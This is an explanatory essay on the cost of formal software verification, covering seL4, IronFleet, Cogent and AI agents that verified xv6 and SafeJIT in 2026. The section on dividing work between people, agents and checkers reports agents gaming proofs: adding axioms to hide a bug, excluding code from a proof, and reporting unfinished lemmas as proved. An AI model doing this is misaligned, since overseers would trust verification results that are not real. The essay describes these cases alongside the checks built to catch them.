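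Aircraft makers have paid high overheads since at least the early 1990s because they can't sell an airliner that regulators won't approve. Their competitors face the same rule, so buyers can't save money by choosing an uncertified airliner. A comparable rule for AI might protect guaranteed-safe systems from cheaper rivals, but aviation's rules have never required full proof. Regulators also took time to accept proof as a standard method. Airbus began using unit proof in 2002, and for most of the following decade it had to justify the method to them as an exception.

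## How proof effort grows with size, and how it was reduced before AI agents

The cost formula used for the Brazilian flight software predicts that doubling a program's size multiplies the work by about 2.2. Proof appears to grow much faster. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as large needs a proof about four times as large. If this holds generally, estimates for a large system based on the cost per line of a small verified kernel will be far too low.

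### The evidence for quadratic growth

The team analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems that make up a large proof, which were proved in about 215,000 lines of Isabelle. They came from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other projects, JinjaThreads (a formalisation of a dialect of Java) and a verified SAT solver.

In this study, the size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions needed to express it, including those that other definitions rely on. For example, the lemma that sorting a list leaves its length unchanged mentions sorting, length and equality. If the definition of sorting uses insertion, and insertion uses "less than or equal to", the statement has a size of five. The size of the proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, plus the lines for every other lemma it depends on within the same project.

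This count can exaggerate how much a lemma involves. "Either the kernel meets its specification or it does not" mentions hundreds of definitions, but it follows from elementary logic in one line. The team therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives the results for each project. R² is the share of the variation in proof size that a quadratic curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit.

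| Project | Lemmas | Idealised size of main theorem | Lines of proof for main theorem | R², raw size | R², idealised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 949 | 32,214 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 453 | 39,821 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
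| SAT solver | 481 | 57 | 21,788 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The raw measure fails badly for confidentiality because many of those lemmas unnecessarily mention large definitions. The idealised measure fixes most of this, but nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished, so it is more useful for explaining past projects than for predicting new ones.

The fitted curves show what doubling means in practice. For the seL4 invariants, a statement of idealised size S needs about

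0.04325S² − 4.399S + 100.4

lines of proof. That is 5,261 lines when S is 400 and 24,261 when S is 800, or 4.6 times as many. The curve for the first refinement gives 3,725 and 13,009 lines, an increase of 3.5 times.

One reason to expect this pattern is that the proof must show that every operation preserves every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 such arguments, and if new features double both numbers, it needs 400. Members of the seL4 team guessed that their effort was growing this way before anyone measured it.

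The statistics are weaker than the high R² values suggest. The data points are not independent, since the proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of the smaller ones it uses. A good quadratic fit also doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 2, because a slightly different power might fit about as well. Some short statements are also very hard to prove. For example, a programmer could write a few lines of code that are correct only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that theorem. Matichuk replies that ordinary software rarely contains such puzzles, and that most of the work is checking each property against each part of the program.

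### From lines of proof to years of work

A longer proof need not take more labour, so the argument needs another step. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort in person-weeks grows in proportion to lines of proof, both for whole projects and for individuals. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, add that the specification of each seL4 system call grows in proportion to the C code that implements it. Together the results suggest that

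effort ∝ proof ∝ (specification)² ∝ (code)².

Klein and colleagues caution that one study measured specifications in lines and the other in definitions, and that the two linear relationships in this chain have little support outside seL4. They also tried to predict the amount of code from the kernel's user manual, using a standard industry method for sizing software, but found only a weak correlation. A manager would therefore need a formal specification before making even a rough estimate.

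Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues tested the quadratic relationship more widely in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, using an online library of 215 Isabelle projects. About half fitted poorly or had too little data. Around 50 had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits among these were mainly software verification projects. But the coefficient of S² in those projects ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300.

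The table above shows the same problem. The SAT solver's main theorem involves 57 definitions, yet its proof is longer than the proof of seL4's confidentiality theorem, which involves 1,323. The quadratic rule therefore predicts fairly well how one project's proof will grow as the project does, but very poorly how much proof a different project will need.

### What splitting a system can save

If verifying a specification of size S takes effort V = cS², dividing it into k equal modules reduces the total effort to V/k, because each module has a specification of size S/k and takes effort c(S/k)² = V/k².

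seL4's kernel-specific proofs took 11 person-years. Proofs for a system with a specification ten times as large would take 1,100 person-years if the system were a single interdependent whole, but 110 if it were divided into ten independent modules, each as large as seL4.

Heiser gives this calculation in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* and warns that it is greatly oversimplified. Modules need specifications for their interfaces, and somebody has to prove that the parts work together. Let the interfaces increase each module's specification by a fraction a, and let G be the cost of the final proof about the whole. The total is then

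(1 + a)²V/k + G.

Splitting a system into modules reduces proof effort only when the interfaces are small. With four modules and a = 0.5, verifying the modules takes 0.56V. With a = 1, it takes V, so splitting the system saves nothing, even before counting G.

The parts of a microkernel are tightly connected because its designers have already moved out everything that could work separately. When seL4 deletes a thread (a running strand of a program), it must remove the thread from the scheduler's queue and from any message queue in which it is waiting, and deal with any capability for replying to it. An invariant about any of these structures can therefore depend on code for the others. Heiser says that every supposedly simpler or more modular equivalent of seL4 has given up some generality or speed. He helped create seL4 and is not a neutral judge, but the point about connected code agrees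 with the team's experience. Donaldson cites the team's report that the boundaries between pieces of proof work were rarely small or stable, although the team did find ways to divide the work.

### Why proof-to-code ratios are a poor measure of progress

Researchers often compare verification projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser's 2025 critique began with an unnamed peer-reviewed paper that gave a ratio of 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 10 for systems verified with solvers. The lower ratio looked like a large gain in efficiency.

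Heiser then collected the underlying sizes, shown here in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is a kernel from Yale, SeKVM is a verified version of Linux's built-in software for running virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of secure services from Microsoft Research. The last two systems are anonymous and use Verus. The final column, which is not from Heiser, divides proof size by the square of specification size.

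| System | Main proof tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| XXX | Solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
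| YYY | Solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The usual ratio of proof to code, like cost per line, ignores how much the proof establishes. Comparing ratios between systems of different sizes also makes sense only if proof grows in proportion to code, and the evidence suggests that it grows faster. If so, a small system will have a better ratio than a large one even if both teams are equally productive.

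SeKVM has a third as much proof per line of code as seL4, but its proof is slightly larger relative to the square of the specification's size. Most of the apparent progress between the two comes from SeKVM being smaller.

The advantage of solvers holds up better after the correction. In the last column, Ironclad and YYY need about a third as much proof as seL4 and SeKVM. Heiser reads a fivefold difference from lines drawn on a graph, but says the lines aren't reliable predictors. XXX doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because even so small a system needs some fixed amount of proof work. The underlying data are also unreliable, since the anonymous paper gave YYY a ratio of 7.5 and the updated sizes give 2.3.

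None of these columns measures labour. A line of Isabelle and a line of Dafny may take very different amounts of time to write, and Matichuk's team tested the quadratic relationship only in Isabelle. Six systems with such different purposes can't establish a trend. The table does show that the falling ratio in the original paper was weak evidence of progress, but not how much progress there was.

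### Letting solvers do the routine work

Before AI agents, most attempts to reduce proof effort either lowered the work per unit of specification, which is c in the formula, or restricted the system so that people had less to prove. Some attempts added tools to proof assistants. For example, Matichuk developed Eisbach, a language that lets people package a repeated pattern of reasoning for reuse, and shortened several existing seL4 proofs with it.

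Solver-based languages such as Dafny and Verus go further. The clearest effort figures come from IronFleet, a 2015 Microsoft Research project that used Dafny to verify two distributed systems. The first, IronRSL, runs copies of a service on several machines so that the service keeps working if some of them fail. The second, IronKV, spreads a data store across several machines.

The IronFleet team proved that each of its two systems always behaves like a single correct machine, and that it eventually makes progress if the network keeps delivering messages. The top-level specifications were only 85 and 34 lines long. The team spent about 3.7 person-years developing the method and building both systems, for 5,114 lines of code, or 0.7 person-years per thousand lines. The comparable figure for seL4, which also includes writing the code, is 2.6. Part of the gap must come from the kind of program,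 since the IronFleet team could use a language designed for proof, while seL4's developers needed C.

The solver proved some lemmas almost on its own. For one that had to hold for all ten actions a server could take, the team wrote only what was true before and after each action. Other proofs needed a lot of help because the solver ran out of time exploring possibilities when it had every definition in the system. The team had to hide definitions and reveal them only where a proof needed them.

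Reuse also saved them a lot of work. The first code for packing and unpacking IronRSL's messages took a person-month to write and verify. The team then spent several more weeks building a general library, after which the part specific to IronRSL took two hours. Such reuse seems uncommon. In the archive that Blanchette and colleagues studied, 106 of the 215 projects neither used another project nor were used by one.

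IronKV's speed was competitive with that of Redis, a popular unverified data store. IronRSL was slower than an unverified competitor, which could handle up to 2.4 times as many requests. The team had to prove each optimisation correct, so it had time for fewer of them. Both systems also lacked some standard features, such as recovery from a crash that wipes a machine's memory.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from data that a program changes in place. The team first wrote versions that never did this, proved them correct, and then replaced the slow parts. Verus makes such changes easier to verify because it works on programs in Rust, a language that restricts which parts of a program can change a piece of data at a given time. Published labour costs for large Verus systems are scarce, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of 849 proof tasks about such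 systems, at an average cost of $13.65 per task attempted.

### Generating the code and its proof together

The seL4 team wrote the kernel's C code by hand from a Haskell prototype, and proving that the two matched took 3 of the 11 kernel-specific person-years. Much of that translation was mechanical, and Cogent, a language from the same research group, automates it. Its compiler takes one program and produces C code, a mathematical description of the program in Isabelle, and a proof that the C matches the description. People then only need to prove that the description meets the specification.

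Cogent can do this because it leaves out loops and recursion, which make automatic proof hard. It also uses linear types, which require a program to use certain values exactly once. If a function receives a buffer, it must pass the buffer on or release it, so one part of the program can't change a buffer that another part is still using. The compiler can therefore update data in place safely, and the person writing the proof can treat each function as a mathematical function. Programmers write loops and shared data structures in a separate C library, which someone has to verify by hand.

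The group wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two operations of one, BilbyFs. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* reports an effort of 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. The operation that writes pending changes to storage required 5,700 lines of proof for 300 lines of Cogent, and the one that looks up a file's record required 1,800 lines of proof for 200. The first operation has 19 lines of proof per line of code, the same ratio as seL4, so Cogent's saving would be hard to see in this ratio, which Heiser later criticised as a measure.

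The comparison with seL4 is biased towards Cogent in several ways. The BilbyFs proof was incomplete, and finishing it might have uncovered new invariants that even the two verified operations had to preserve. File systems are also easier to divide into separate parts than microkernels. And if effort grows with the square of size, a small program will take less effort per line than a large one in any language. Klein and colleagues more cautiously estimated that Cogent reduces verification effort by a third to a half.

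In early measurements, the Cogent file systems moved data as fast as handwritten C but used about twice as much processor time. In later tests with ordinary applications, three out of four ran within 5% of the C version's speed, while unpacking a large archive took 20% longer. In the worst cases, where the code copied data inside a tight loop, an operation could be ten times slower.

Cogent would have been a bad choice for seL4 itself, because a kernel needs so many shared data structures that much of its code would have ended up in the C library, outside the automatic proof.

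### Restricting the design

Some researchers have tried to eliminate handwritten proofs. In push-button verification, designers make a system simple enough for a solver to check every possible path through it. For example, when a program asks for a page of memory, an ordinary kernel might search its records for a free one, and a proof about that search needs a loop invariant. A push-button design could instead make the program name the page it wants. The kernel then only has to check whether that page is free, and the solver can verify this step without human help.

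The method moves labour from proof into design, and the application has to do work that the kernel used to do. It also stops working once the number of paths becomes too large. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes automated techniques of this kind as severely limited in the complexity of code they can tackle. The method has an advantage in principle, but figures for the labour saved are hard to find.

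LionsOS, the operating system they describe, applies the modularity calculation on a larger scale. It runs on seL4, which isolates its components, and each component has one job. A network card's driver deals only with the hardware, and a separate component decides how programs share the connection. The driver handles the addresses of data buffers but can't access the data inside them. A proof about the driver therefore wouldn't need to mention how programs share the network, and changing the sharing policy shouldn't invalidate the proof.

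LionsOS also uses simple rules for each device instead of general ones. Linux's scheduler, which is designed to suit nearly every kind of computer, grew from about 11,000 lines of code in 2011 to more than 30,000. LionsOS avoids this growth by serving only embedded systems, such as those in cars and aircraft, whose components are known in advance.

Splitting an operating system into many parts has usually made it slower, because the processor has to switch between them. One earlier attempt to break up Linux reduced its file-system throughput by about 18%. LionsOS performed better than Linux and the other systems its developers tested, even on workloads with frequent switching. This suggests that a modular design need not be slow, at least for embedded systems. The 2025 LionsOS paper left verification for later, so it is still unknown whether the design reduces proof effort.

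### Keeping a proof valid

All these figures describe the first proof of a system, but most software keeps changing. Donaldson recalls a well-known 1979 attack on verification by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that a researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if it stayed the same, but real programs constantly need changes. They expected the new proof after each change to be as hard as the first.

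seL4's history contradicts the strongest form of this claim. Its team could keep most of the old proof after every change they reported. Even adding interrupts and new memory features took only about 32% of the effort already invested.

A milder version of the objection holds up. Adding reply capabilities took 17% of the original proof effort, so six changes like it would take about as much effort as the first proof. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were also right that the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its consequences, which makes it hard for a company to promise a release date. Ringer and colleagues describe the same problem in proof assistants generally, where a seemingly unrelated change can break a proof.

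Solvers reduce the work of writing a proof but create a maintenance problem. Suppose a program relies on the fact that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original, or D(E(m)) = m for every message m. The solver can't try every possible message, so it typically applies the fact only when an expression of the form D(E(…)) appears. A harmless edit may change which expressions appear, or the order in which the solver processes them. The solver may then fail to apply the fact, or waste time applying others, and a proof that used to succeed fails. The error message gives the programmer little idea of what to change.

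Amazon Web Services has used Dafny heavily and helped to develop it. According to Donaldson, the company has said this instability is one reason more of its teams didn't adopt the language, and it has published advice on structuring code to avoid the problem. A solver-based project can therefore take little effort at first and still take a lot to maintain. The IronFleet figure of 3.7 person-years wouldn't show this, because it doesn't include a long period of maintenance.

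### Two forecasts by the same expert

In 2016 Heiser expected verified software to become as cheap as ordinary software within a few years. Heiser estimated the original cost gap at two to three times and thought Cogent had already at least halved it. Klein and colleagues, from the same research group, put the gap at about five times, so the goal may have been further away than Heiser thought.

By April 2025 Heiser was much more pessimistic. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* predicts that nobody will verify anything really like seL4 at significantly lower cost any time soon, and says automated solvers have almost no chance of handling a system that complex.

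The first forecast was about software in general and the second about microkernels, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but the first was wrong about timing. Nine years later, Heiser and colleagues still considered the cost of seL4-style verification too high for most systems. The technical idea behind the optimism did work. Cogent removed the manual proof between a high-level program and its C code, but only for code that fitted the language's restrictions. The evidence that this saved effort came from two file-system operations, and Heiser had warned at the time against drawing broad conclusions from such small examples.

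The second forecast came into doubt sooner. In 2026 Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel of similar size to seL4, in 102 days. xv6 is a simpler teaching system and their theorem leaves out some of what the seL4 team proved, so Heiser could fairly say that it isn't "like seL4". The result also doesn't bear on the prediction about solvers, because the agents wrote proofs for a proof checker instead of relying on a solver to find them. Still, it makes it much less plausible that a kernel like seL4 would take another 11 person-years.

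Heiser's 2025 argument was mainly about the size of the proof, and he may well be right about that. A tightly connected kernel probably needs about as many lines of proof as it ever did. But converting those lines into person-years depends on how fast people write them. If an agent writes most of the lines, a proof of the same length can take far less human labour.

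## What AI agents did to the cost of proof in 2025 and 2026

Donaldson, who had no previous experience with Lean, used AI to write a sizeable proof in it, and regards the frontier models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. Over the following year, researchers used AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel, a JavaScript engine and a collection of security software. Each project recorded at least some of the human effort involved, which shows roughly how much less work proof took and what people still had to do.

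### How people, agents and checkers divide the work

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs for long periods without a person approving each step. In these projects, people decided what to prove and how to organise the proof. Agents wrote most of the specifications of individual functions and nearly all of the proofs. A proof assistant or solver-based verifier then accepted or rejected each attempt.

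Aria, the system that Kan and colleagues used on the Iris library, returns Rocq's errors to an agent so that it can correct its proof. Suppose the agent has to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and its last step offers the assumption P as a proof of Q. Rocq rejects that step, and Aria sends the agent the line number, the error message and the remaining goal, Q. The agent can then revise the proof and retry, up to 30 times. On the 4,257 Iris lemmas, 79.2% of first attempts succeeded, and lemmas needed about half a retry on average.

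As long as the checker is sound, meaning it accepts only valid proofs, an unreliable author wastes only time and computing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so an agent that fails nine times in ten needs about ten. The proof that finally passes is as good as one an expert got right the first time. In code review, by contrast, every wrong attempt gives the reviewer another chance to miss a mistake.

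This reasoning holds only if the agent can't change what it was asked to prove. Proof tools let users assume a statement without proving it, which helps with unfinished work but also makes cheating easy. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify the xv6 function that allocates file records, the agent missed a bug. It altered the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar behaviour at the German security company secunet. An agent made failing proofs pass by assuming the facts it needed, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, is legitimately left outside the proof. Aria avoids some of this by automatically blocking new axioms and placeholders and by checking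 that every lemma is still present and unchanged.

People don't have to trust the agents' specifications of individual functions either, as long as the final theorem is right. If an agent's specification of a kernel's memory allocator is too weak, the proofs of functions that call the allocator will fail, and if it describes behavior the code doesn't have, the allocator's own proof will fail. Agents can still waste a lot of time by weakening specifications to make the next proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this problem by putting each function's specification, machine code and proof in separate files, which made it clear which files an agent was supposed to change.

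### Two people, 102 days and 6,058 prompts

Kaashoek and Zeldovich published their proof of xv6 in September 2026 and extended it in October. The extended theorem describes what can appear on the computer's console. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. The theorem covers the kernel, its command shell and several small programs, and it still holds if the power fails and the machine restarts.

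The two researchers supervised the agents through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with up to eight sessions running at once. Agents were active for 1,272 hours, just over half of the 102 days. Between them, the researchers typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". In the longer prompts, the researchers mostly told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. These totals are slightly low because the software had deleted the transcripts of roughly 9% of the sessions.

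If both researchers worked full-time for the whole period, they spent 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 per thousand lines of code. This probably overstates their labour, since the agents worked alone for long stretches. The estimate includes developing the method, but not writing xv6, which already existed.

Labour fell because agents wrote the proof quickly, not because it was shorter. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which agents wrote 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest. About 725,000 of the agent-written lines concern the kernel. That is 109 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with about 27 per verified line for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because the proof deals with individual machine instructions rather than C, and partly because agents often spelled out each special case instead of calling general-purpose automation, since the longer proofs were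 faster to check.

Agents did best when someone had already specified a function clearly. When the goal was vaguer, they sometimes spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to finishing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then stopped the agent, threw its work away and wrote a more precise goal based on what had gone wrong. Three major parts of the proof, including the file system's recovery from crashes, took three attempts each.

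Researchers could sometimes add agents instead of giving more guidance themselves. One agent spent about two days failing to adapt the proof of the disk cache to a more realistic model of memory, in which processor cores can briefly read different values from the same address. The researchers then asked two other agents to review its plans. The three agents passed a design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and each round exposed new problems. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

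The work also exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel and one in its text-search program. One of the kernel bugs let a user crash the kernel by creating enough links to one file to overflow a counter.

### What the subscription price hides

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions and also rented several cloud machines. A subscription costs the same however much of its usage limit a customer uses, so this figure may be a poor guide to what the computing would cost at metered prices.

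The project's token counts allow a rough estimate of its cost. An agent's model has to process the conversation so far at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. The table uses Anthropic's launch prices for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. These prices are only a guide, because the project used several models with different prices.

| Tokens | Number | Assumed price per million | Cost |
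|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 171.8 billion | $0.50 | $85,900 |
| New input | 2.5 billion | $5 | $12,500 |
| Output | 235.3 million | $25 | $5,900 |
| Total | | | $104,300 |

On these assumptions, the tokens would have cost about 35 times as much as the subscriptions, or $16 per line of kernel code. Most of that is for rereading old text. If the provider charged the full input price for cached text, the total would be about $880,000.

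At $200,000 per person-year, the two researchers' time would have cost up to $112,000, about as much as the tokens at metered prices. Together they come to about $216,000, or $32 a line. The seL4 team put its verified kernel at $362 a line, although that figure also includes writing the kernel.

### The cost of updating the xv6 proof

The xv6 theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit to the source can move functions to new addresses and invalidate proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would have wanted to repair those proofs after each recompilation.

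They updated the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of those updates.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median agent time | 35 minutes |
| Median prompts | 2 |
| Shortest update | 2 minutes |
| Longest update | 12.2 hours |
| Total for 25 updates | 39.5 hours and 157 prompts |

The total was only 1.8% of the agents' working time. The agents also became better equipped during the project because the researchers had them write scripts for routine changes in addresses.

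Almost all of the changes in these updates were mechanical, so the median is a poor guide to the work needed when a new feature breaks central invariants, as reply capabilities did in seL4. In the longest update, the source had gained a new check, so an agent had to change a specification as well as addresses. Strengthening specifications was also slow. While proving the "echo" theorem, the researchers found weaknesses in their system-call specifications one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour.

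Changes to the hardware model could also take many hours of agent time. Updating the official RISC-V model to fix a bug in how it handled page tables took 10.9 hours, while two smaller updates took 1.7 and 0.8 hours. But an agent later translated the entire development from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version was about half as long and checked about five times faster.

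Donaldson points out that automatic proof repair would greatly weaken the 1979 objection that every modified program needs a new proof. The xv6 updates support this for small edits. They also suggest that a team could keep its proof current during development instead of waiting for the code to stop changing.

### SafeJIT: one person and 182 prompts

Web browsers contain just-in-time compilers, which translate parts of a program into machine code while it runs. A mistake in one can let a malicious website corrupt the browser's memory. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with such a compiler and a proof that no input can crash its RISC-V and x86-64 versions. The proof has to cover every piece of machine code the compiler could generate, because that code doesn't exist until a program runs.

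| | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 6,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 485,000 lines of Lean |
| Researchers | 2 | 1 |
| Elapsed time | 102 days | 29 days |
| Human prompts | 6,058 | 182 |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 71 million |

At the token prices used for xv6, SafeJIT would have cost about $7,000. Its lower cost has several possible explanations. The theorem is much weaker, because it doesn't guarantee that JavaScript programs produce the right answers. The engine uses a single thread, while xv6 runs on several processor cores. Ebner could also change the engine's design to make the proof easier. The project reused parts of the xv6 team's framework and may have used better models. The figures can't show how much each difference mattered.

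Of the 182 prompts, 68 were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" and another 14 asked an agent to merge its work. The rest included some important decisions. On the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, a method for reasoning about one part of memory without considering the rest. The agent then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. A supervisor who didn't know the method might have let it continue much longer.

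Ebner didn't need to read most of the proof, only to check at each milestone that the theorem hadn't changed, that no proof contained a placeholder, and that the agents had used only the expected axioms and avoided one shortcut that relies on compiled code. The agents' own reports were less reliable than these checks. One agent reported a lemma as proved although it still contained a placeholder, then found and fixed the mistake in its next step.

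For the x86-64 version, a single agent spent the first week adapting the engine, building the processor model and preparing shared parts of the proof. It then wrote specifications for the remaining functions and handed groups of them to other agents, usually about six at a time. They finished the main theorem in three days. The seL4 team had found it hard to keep the boundaries between people's proof tasks small and stable. This result suggests that agents may handle that problem better, at least when they have an existing proof to use as a pattern.

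An AI agent also wrote the report on SafeJIT, using the project's files and session logs, and Ebner had not yet released the engine or its proofs. It doesn't matter who wrote the proofs, because the proof checker verifies them, but it doesn't verify the account of how much work people did.

SafeJIT also provides a rare comparison between the time to write a program and the time to prove something about it. An agent produced the first engine in under two hours. The first verified version took about ten working days, or 80 hours at eight hours a day, so adding the proof multiplied the elapsed time by at least 40. That overstates the overhead relative to a finished product, because an unverified engine would also need testing and repairs before it could be safely released. The proof still took little time in absolute terms, and the ratio was so high because AI had also shortened the time needed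 to write the code.

### Industrial work and the claim of a 20- to 40-fold saving

Philipp's project covers a wider range of software. Its 77,700 lines include encryption routines, programs for secure network connections and a messaging client. Except for one data structure, AI agents wrote the software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language that is designed for proof. The GNATprove verifier used automated solvers to prove 49,280 obligations, the individual facts needed to show that code meets its specification. An obligation might be that an array index is always within bounds.

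Most of the collection is proved only to avoid run-time errors such as overflows and invalid memory access. Simpler components, including the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange method, have proofs of functional correctness. The more complex programs relied on tests to check that they behaved correctly, and those tests caught defects that the proofs had missed.

Philipp reports measured effort for three parts of the collection: the encryption schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and a prototype of the SSH remote-login protocol. Together they took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in metered model charges. The supervisor wrote no code or proofs. Other parts reportedly took comparable effort, but the 16 hours do not cover all 77,700 lines.

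The claimed 20- to 40-fold saving in labor is based on FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on developing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20.

Philipp calls this comparison illustrative, and small changes to its assumptions would change the result. If an experienced developer could have done the job in two weeks, the reduction in labour would be between 7-fold and 13-fold. The comparison also counts only human supervision and leaves out the verifier's running time, which is hours for a full run. It is still useful evidence that a company can get proofs of limited properties with very little labour.

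In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks manually proving that every accepted transaction could pay its fees in a mathematical model of Monad's payment rules. They think agents could now do more than 95% of that proof and cut the work to less than one person-week, but they haven't tested this by repeating the original task. In January 2026, OpenAI's Codex adapted the model to a new feature and proved the result again almost automatically.

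The company also found that agents could spend days trying to prove a false statement. When its engineers asked for a counterexample, the same kind of agent often found one immediately. Searching for counterexamples before starting a proof is therefore a quick way to avoid some of the wasted computing.

### What the benchmarks add

Benchmarks measure a narrower skill, because someone has already written the statement to prove. They do provide larger samples than a handful of projects.

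| Task | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 theorems | 27.06% of 340 | 51.67% of 660 |
| Lemmas about regular languages | About one in eight | All 318 |
| Lemmas about Rust's standard libraries | – | All 217 |
| Verified Lean programs from specifications | – | 95.0% of 423 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported the seL4 result in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). They trained a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, on explanations of existing seL4 proofs, excluding the theorems they planned to test it on. The model writes a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle along the way. A company could run the model on its own computers, but the model's score is a poor guide to what a frontier agent could do with repeated feedback.

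Kan and colleagues let their agent keep revising its proofs, and it proved every lemma they gave it from the regular-language and Rust projects. The 4,257 Iris lemmas took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes each, though the hardest took 4.7 hours. All these lemmas already had published proofs, which a model could have seen in training. The team responds that the agent's proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. They also gave the agent 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved all of them in under two hours. That makes simple copying less likely, although Rocq versions of the same mathematics already existed.

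Cheaper models are catching up on short proofs. In a test on 40 Iris lemmas, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all of them but took about seven times as long as Claude Opus 4.7. Across the wider library, the open model often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus could produce proofs of more than 200 lines.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on the harder task of writing both a program and its proof from a given specification. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks when it could search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 model calls per task. Models performed much better when they could use tools and revise their work, and better still with a larger budget. These tasks are far smaller than verifying a kernel.

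### How xv6 differs from seL4

AI may not account for the whole difference between the 102 days and the 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof for seL4, because the projects differed in several other ways.

The seL4 and xv6 proofs each cover things the other does not. seL4's proofs cover every system call and confidentiality, while the final xv6 theorem covers a limited set of console commands. For other commands, it guarantees only that the kernel's own invariants continue to hold. The xv6 proof goes further in covering several processor cores, a disk that writes directly to memory, the boot code and a file system that survives power failures.

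xv6 is also a teaching system, whereas the seL4 team had to verify code optimised for speed. On the other hand, Kaashoek and Zeldovich mostly made the proof fit the existing kernel, while the seL4 verification team could ask for changes.

Tools had also improved since the seL4 team spent nine person-years building its own. The xv6 project started from Iris and an official mathematical model of RISC-V processors, though it still had to build its own framework on top of them. Human experts with the same tools would probably have needed less time than the seL4 team. Nobody has verified xv6 without AI, so the share of the saving that came from agents is unknown.

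The supervisors were also unusually well qualified. Kaashoek helped create xv6, and both researchers had been publishing verified file systems since 2015. Agents were worst at choosing abstractions, and the supervisors could recognise a bad choice and tell the agent what to use instead. A team without that background might pay the same token prices and get stuck much more often.

Donaldson's own experience suggests that AI makes it much easier to start using a proof assistant. But Donaldson doesn't expect AI to help much with deep expertise, which comes partly from being stuck on a problem for a while. If Donaldson is right, there will probably be many more people who know enough to use these tools and fewer who understand them thoroughly. That could limit larger projects if designing the proof still requires someone with a thorough understanding.

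## The costs that remain: specifications, models and trusted parts

A proof checker compares one piece of mathematics with another, and it can't tell whether either describes anything outside the computer. Let B be the set of things a program can do on a real machine, and M the set of things it can do in a mathematical model of that machine. Let S be the behaviour that the specification allows, and I the behaviour that people would accept. The proof establishes that

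M ⊆ S.

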